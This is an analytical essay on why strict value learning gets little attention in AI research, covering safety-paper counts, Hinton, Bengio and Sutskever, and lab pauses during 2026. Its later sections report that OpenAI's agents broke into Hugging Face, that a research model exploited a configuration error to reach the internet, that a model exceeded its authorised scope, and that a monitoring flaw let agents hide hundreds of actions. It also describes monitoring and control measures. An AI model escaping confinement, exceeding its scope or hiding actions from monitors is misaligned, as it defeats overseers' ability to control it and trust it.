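| Scalable oversight (helping people judge work they can't easily check) | 164 | 7% |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% |
| Nine others | 159 | 7% |

Papers on value learning most likely fall under alignment training, scalable oversight or agent foundations, a small theoretical subfield with 27 papers. Those three categories contain 648 papers, or 1.2% of everything the conferences accepted. Far fewer must be about ambitious value learning, since papers on RLHF and its variants would also fall under alignment training. Some work on inferring rewards from behaviour may have been classified outside safety, for example under robotics, but most of that is narrow value learning.

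Headcounts show a similar pattern. Only one of the 70 organisations, the Meaning Alignment Institute, was categorised under value learning, and it had three staff. Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, where cooperative inverse reinforcement learning comes from, was in a different category. Including all of its people would bring value learning to only 2% or 3% of the headcount.

About two-thirds of the safety papers are about finding out what a model does or stopping it from doing harm. Both are useful to researchers working on value learning, who need to check what a model has learned. But red-teaming cannot show what a person really wants, such as whether a viewer wants another episode.

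Researchers do neglect value learning in the strict sense, including most of the safety field, where many people expect AGI soon and are very worried about it. Some think that learning human values in full is the wrong target, and that a system that reliably does what its operator asks would be enough. Others find it easier to make progress on something they can measure. These reasons aren't complacency, and they would apply even to someone who expected AGI in 2080.

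### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton is the closest example of a leading researcher who came to see a near-term path to AGI and then changed his work. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

He had also changed his mind about methods. He had been looking for learning algorithms that could run on more brain-like hardware, because he assumed that imitating the brain more closely would make AI better. By early 2023 he suspected that existing networks might already learn in a better way than the brain does. A thousand copies of a network can each read different material and share what they learn by combining their parameter changes, whereas people can only pass on what they can put into words.

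Hinton's beliefs changed first, and he then moved towards safety, as the urgency prediction implies. But he took up public warnings rather than value learning research. He has suggested that companies use about a third of their computing power for safety. In 2025 he proposed giving AI something like a mother's instinct to care for her child, which is a goal for value learning without a method for reaching it. His age may also have affected his choice of work. He was 75 when he left Google, and he told MIT Technology Review that he was getting too old for technical work that requires remembering lots of details, so he might have stopped doing most of it anyway.

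Bengio's change went further. In March 2023 he signed the open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, and that July he told a US Senate committee that human-level AI might be years or decades away rather than decades or centuries. He has said he knew the arguments about dangerous AI for years but didn't take them seriously enough, partly because people want to feel good about their own work. His attitude before 2023 fits both the building prediction and the too-early prediction.

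He then led an international scientific report on AI safety for a group of governments, and in June 2025 launched LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI. This system would have no goals of its own. It would propose theories to explain the data, estimate how likely each one is, and use them all to answer questions. It could be used to check the plans of other AI systems.

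Suppose an AI agent plans to delete an old database. The checker estimates a 99% chance that a backup exists, in which case deletion is harmless, and a 1% chance that there is no backup, in which case deletion has a 50% chance of causing serious harm. The total risk is 1% of 50%, or 0.5%. If the company's limit is 0.01%, the checker blocks the plan, even though it estimates that deletion would probably be harmless.

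Such a checker needs to know what counts as serious harm, which takes some value learning, but much less than a system would need to work out everything people want. Bengio therefore responded to a shorter timeline by looking for a way to avoid most of the value-learning problem. His methods changed less than his purpose, since Scientist AI builds on techniques for sampling many possible explanations that he had been developing since 2021, before he revised his timeline.

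Mila, the Montreal institute Yoshua Bengio founded, led 46 of the conference safety papers, second only to the fellowship programme MATS, with 48. The classifier credited non-commercial organisations leniently, so Mila's lead over the commercial laboratories may not be real.

The cases of Hinton and Bengio can't show how researchers typically react, because a researcher who starts to expect AGI within ten years and keeps building models doesn't make the news. In the AI Impacts surveys, opinions about the value of alignment work barely changed when the forecast date for HLMI moved much closer. If most researchers reacted as Hinton and Bengio did, those opinions should have changed much more.

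### Sutskever and the 20% pledge

Sutskever believed in large neural networks long before he worked on alignment. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI, whose aim was AGI, but he began leading an alignment team only in July 2023, when OpenAI announced Superalignment. His years as OpenAI's chief scientist fit the building prediction better than the urgency prediction.

OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Sutskever led with Jan Leike, had four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI said in its announcement that such AI could arrive within the decade, so a shorter timeline may have caused the change. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and have it do much of the work. This plan would leave much of the problem to better models, but people would work on it in the meantime.

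One of the team's experiments came close to value learning. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, to simulate people supervising a system smarter than they are. On language tasks, GPT-4 often did much better than the weaker model, and an extra training technique brought it close to the level of GPT-3.5. It did considerably worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task most like learning what people want.

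In July 2023, OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". Because that amount was fixed, it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI added computing power. If the total tripled every year, the promised amount would be under 7% of it after one year and about 2% after two.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team's allocation never came close to 20%. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and the company broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

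OpenAI's pledge is the best example of a laboratory's leaders seeing a short path to AGI, saying publicly that alignment was urgent, and then using their resources for something else. The leaders were not necessarily complacent. ChatGPT had become a huge success, every chip had a profitable alternative use, and rivals were catching up. Those pressures would have existed even if nobody at OpenAI had held any view about AGI.

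Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence the following month, with a stated plan to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. By November 2025 he no longer thought scaling was enough. In his interview with Patel he suggested that an AI's failure to learn human values reliably may be another case of poor generalisation. If so, the same research could improve both capabilities and value learning. He remained interested in alignment after losing confidence in a clear path to AGI, which is hard to explain if belief in such a path determines how much attention a researcher pays to alignment.

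### Policies and pauses in 2026

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy included a commitment to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic dropped this commitment in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to reports that month by Semafor and Transformer, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

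Someone who expects AGI very soon and is very worried about it could support this change. A six-month pause uses up a fortieth of the remaining time if AGI is twenty years away, and a company can probably catch up, but it uses up a quarter if AGI is two years away. A company that thinks its rivals are less careful may conclude that pausing alone would make things worse. Expecting AGI soon can therefore make a laboratory less willing to pause, even as it makes the people there more worried.

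The mood had changed by July 2026, when an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* came out. Amodei used the same phrase for his essay in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Endorsing a slower pace takes little effort, so the interruptions to training and releases matter more.

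| When | Company | What it did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI | announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and kept its largest planned run on hold | its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and signs that its next model might have critical cyber capabilities |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | paused training of its most capable models until 1 October | a research model had got onto the internet |
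| September 2026 | OpenAI | shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | delayed pre-training its next model until at least January | stronger security and better alignment |

In July a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives this as one reason for the August pause and describes the work done during it, which was mostly on security, such as isolating the computers that run code written by models. OpenAI also required monitoring of all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. If the monitoring system flags a serious breach, the staff on call are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that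 it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models being watched.

That takes real resources, though it isn't the 20% OpenAI promised to Superalignment. Those resources go to catching bad behaviour rather than teaching a model what people want. The alignment work OpenAI lists includes better reward models, more training in honesty and less rewarding of tricks that exploit a flawed test. All of it extends RLHF and related methods.

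The September pause followed the same pattern. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI blocked the access, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training.

The problem behind the shelved release, which Reuters reported citing the Wall Street Journal, is closer to one of value learning. A model that goes beyond its authorised scope either hasn't correctly learned what people want or doesn't act on it. OpenAI gave up a product by holding the model back, although releasing it so soon after two embarrassing incidents could have done the company more harm.

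OpenAI also fired three safety researchers around this time. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that they had raised concerns about new model designs that could speed up capabilities but be harder to understand. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, not for speaking out. The researchers dispute this, and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety. Outsiders can't tell which account is true. But if the researchers are right about the designs, OpenAI, which now relies heavily on monitoring its models, is considering changes that would make them harder to monitor.

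### What has happened since October

On 22 October the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

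Anthropic's delay is more interesting because no incident forced it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company acted "proactively" and wanted a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. He calls six weeks very substantial given that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. RogerDearnaley, commenting on the post, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If that lasts, it is better evidence of changed priorities than the delay.

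Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that, under another new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, which it attributed to protecting the model's weights (its parameters) from theft. Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading. The 14-day rule exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

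These are good reasons not to treat the delay as a large sacrifice, but they don't show that it was fake. Tech Trenches accepts that something was delayed, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. The difference between the two explanations matters more here, because protecting a model from theft does nothing to improve its values. The most relevant fact is how much of the six weeks was spent on alignment, and Anthropic hasn't made it possible to check that.

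Whether the delay is long enough depends on how hard alignment is. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would require a deal with China because America's lead is much shorter than that. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, and that developers can make the risks very small by making good choices. Both men expect very capable AI soon, but they disagree about how much time alignment needs, and that disagreement affects their recommendations more than their timelines do.

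### Other explanations

Belief in a short path to AGI can't by itself explain why the laboratories changed course during 2026, because their leaders already held it. Amodei had believed in scaling since 2017, and he still did at both the loosening in February and the delay in November. He says that progress sped up sharply in the summer, so his sense of urgency may have grown, but several other things changed too.

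Incidents explain OpenAI's timing well. The company says two of its interruptions came soon after its agents got into places they shouldn't have. Competition explains why Anthropic weakened its commitment when it feared falling behind, and why four rivals found it easier to endorse a slower pace together. Neither explains Anthropic's November delay as well, because the company acted alone and says no incident prompted it. Reputation could explain the delay, since Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and was asking Congress to impose longer waits on everyone.

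Publication rewards explain much of the growth in papers. The share of safety papers rose especially fast between 2023 and 2024, just after the HLMI dates moved closer, which looks like urgency. But language models had also become cheap to study by then, and anyone could measure how often a trick got past a chatbot's refusals. Of the 2019 safety papers, 5 of 9 had a known safety organisation or funder behind them, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the newcomers are therefore from outside the community that has worried about AGI for years. They also favour subjects with clear measurements. The conferences accepted 298 papers on adversarial robustness but only 34 on scheming and deception, and nine on control, the study of how to use an AI safely even if it is trying to cause harm. (Some of that work appears elsewhere.)

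Philanthropy funds less alignment research than its reputation suggests. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest charitable funder in the count, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, about 5% of the total. Commercial money probably matters more, and it mostly supports the kinds of alignment that customers notice.

Selection is the hardest explanation to rule out. A student who reads a lot about AGI and comes to expect it soon might apply to both a frontier laboratory and a safety team, then join whichever makes an offer. A later survey would find that people in both places expect AGI earlier than other researchers do, though nobody there had changed what they work on because of when they expected AGI.

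Employers strengthen this sorting. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates mention such practices mainly to get hired. Even if they are all sincere, a laboratory that attracts people who care about safety will do more safety work than one would expect from its leaders' beliefs about AGI.

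Amodei's history also makes it hard to say whether his belief in a path to AGI came before his choice of work. He writes in his November essay that he joined the field in 2014 because of the progress he had seen, and that he was working on AI's risks by 2016. He wrote down his scaling hypothesis in 2017. He may have believed it earlier, but there is no sign that belief in a clear path first drew him towards safety work or away from it.

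### Which prediction fits

The urgency prediction best fits what individual researchers have done. Hinton and Bengio moved towards safety work within months of changing their minds about when AGI would arrive, and no comparable leading researcher is known to have dropped safety work after coming to see a path to AGI. Hinton's and Bengio's earlier careers also fit the too-early prediction, which is that people start safety work once AGI seems close. Sutskever is a partial exception, since he spent years building AI systems before he turned to alignment.

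Organisations fit the building prediction better, at least until the autumn of 2026. OpenAI underfunded the team that was supposed to prepare for superintelligence, and three years later it stopped training so that it could repair its security after its agents had broken out. A company that expects to fix problems as they come up behaves this way, and competition gives it a reason to do so whatever its leaders believe. Anthropic's delay is the first substantial departure from this pattern, if alignment work accounts for as much of the delay as Amodei says.

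None of the three predictions explains why strict value learning gets so little attention. Hinton turned to public warnings, Bengio to a system without goals, and the laboratories to monitoring and better versions of RLHF. Several of them acted with real urgency, but on problems that looked more manageable than strict value learning.
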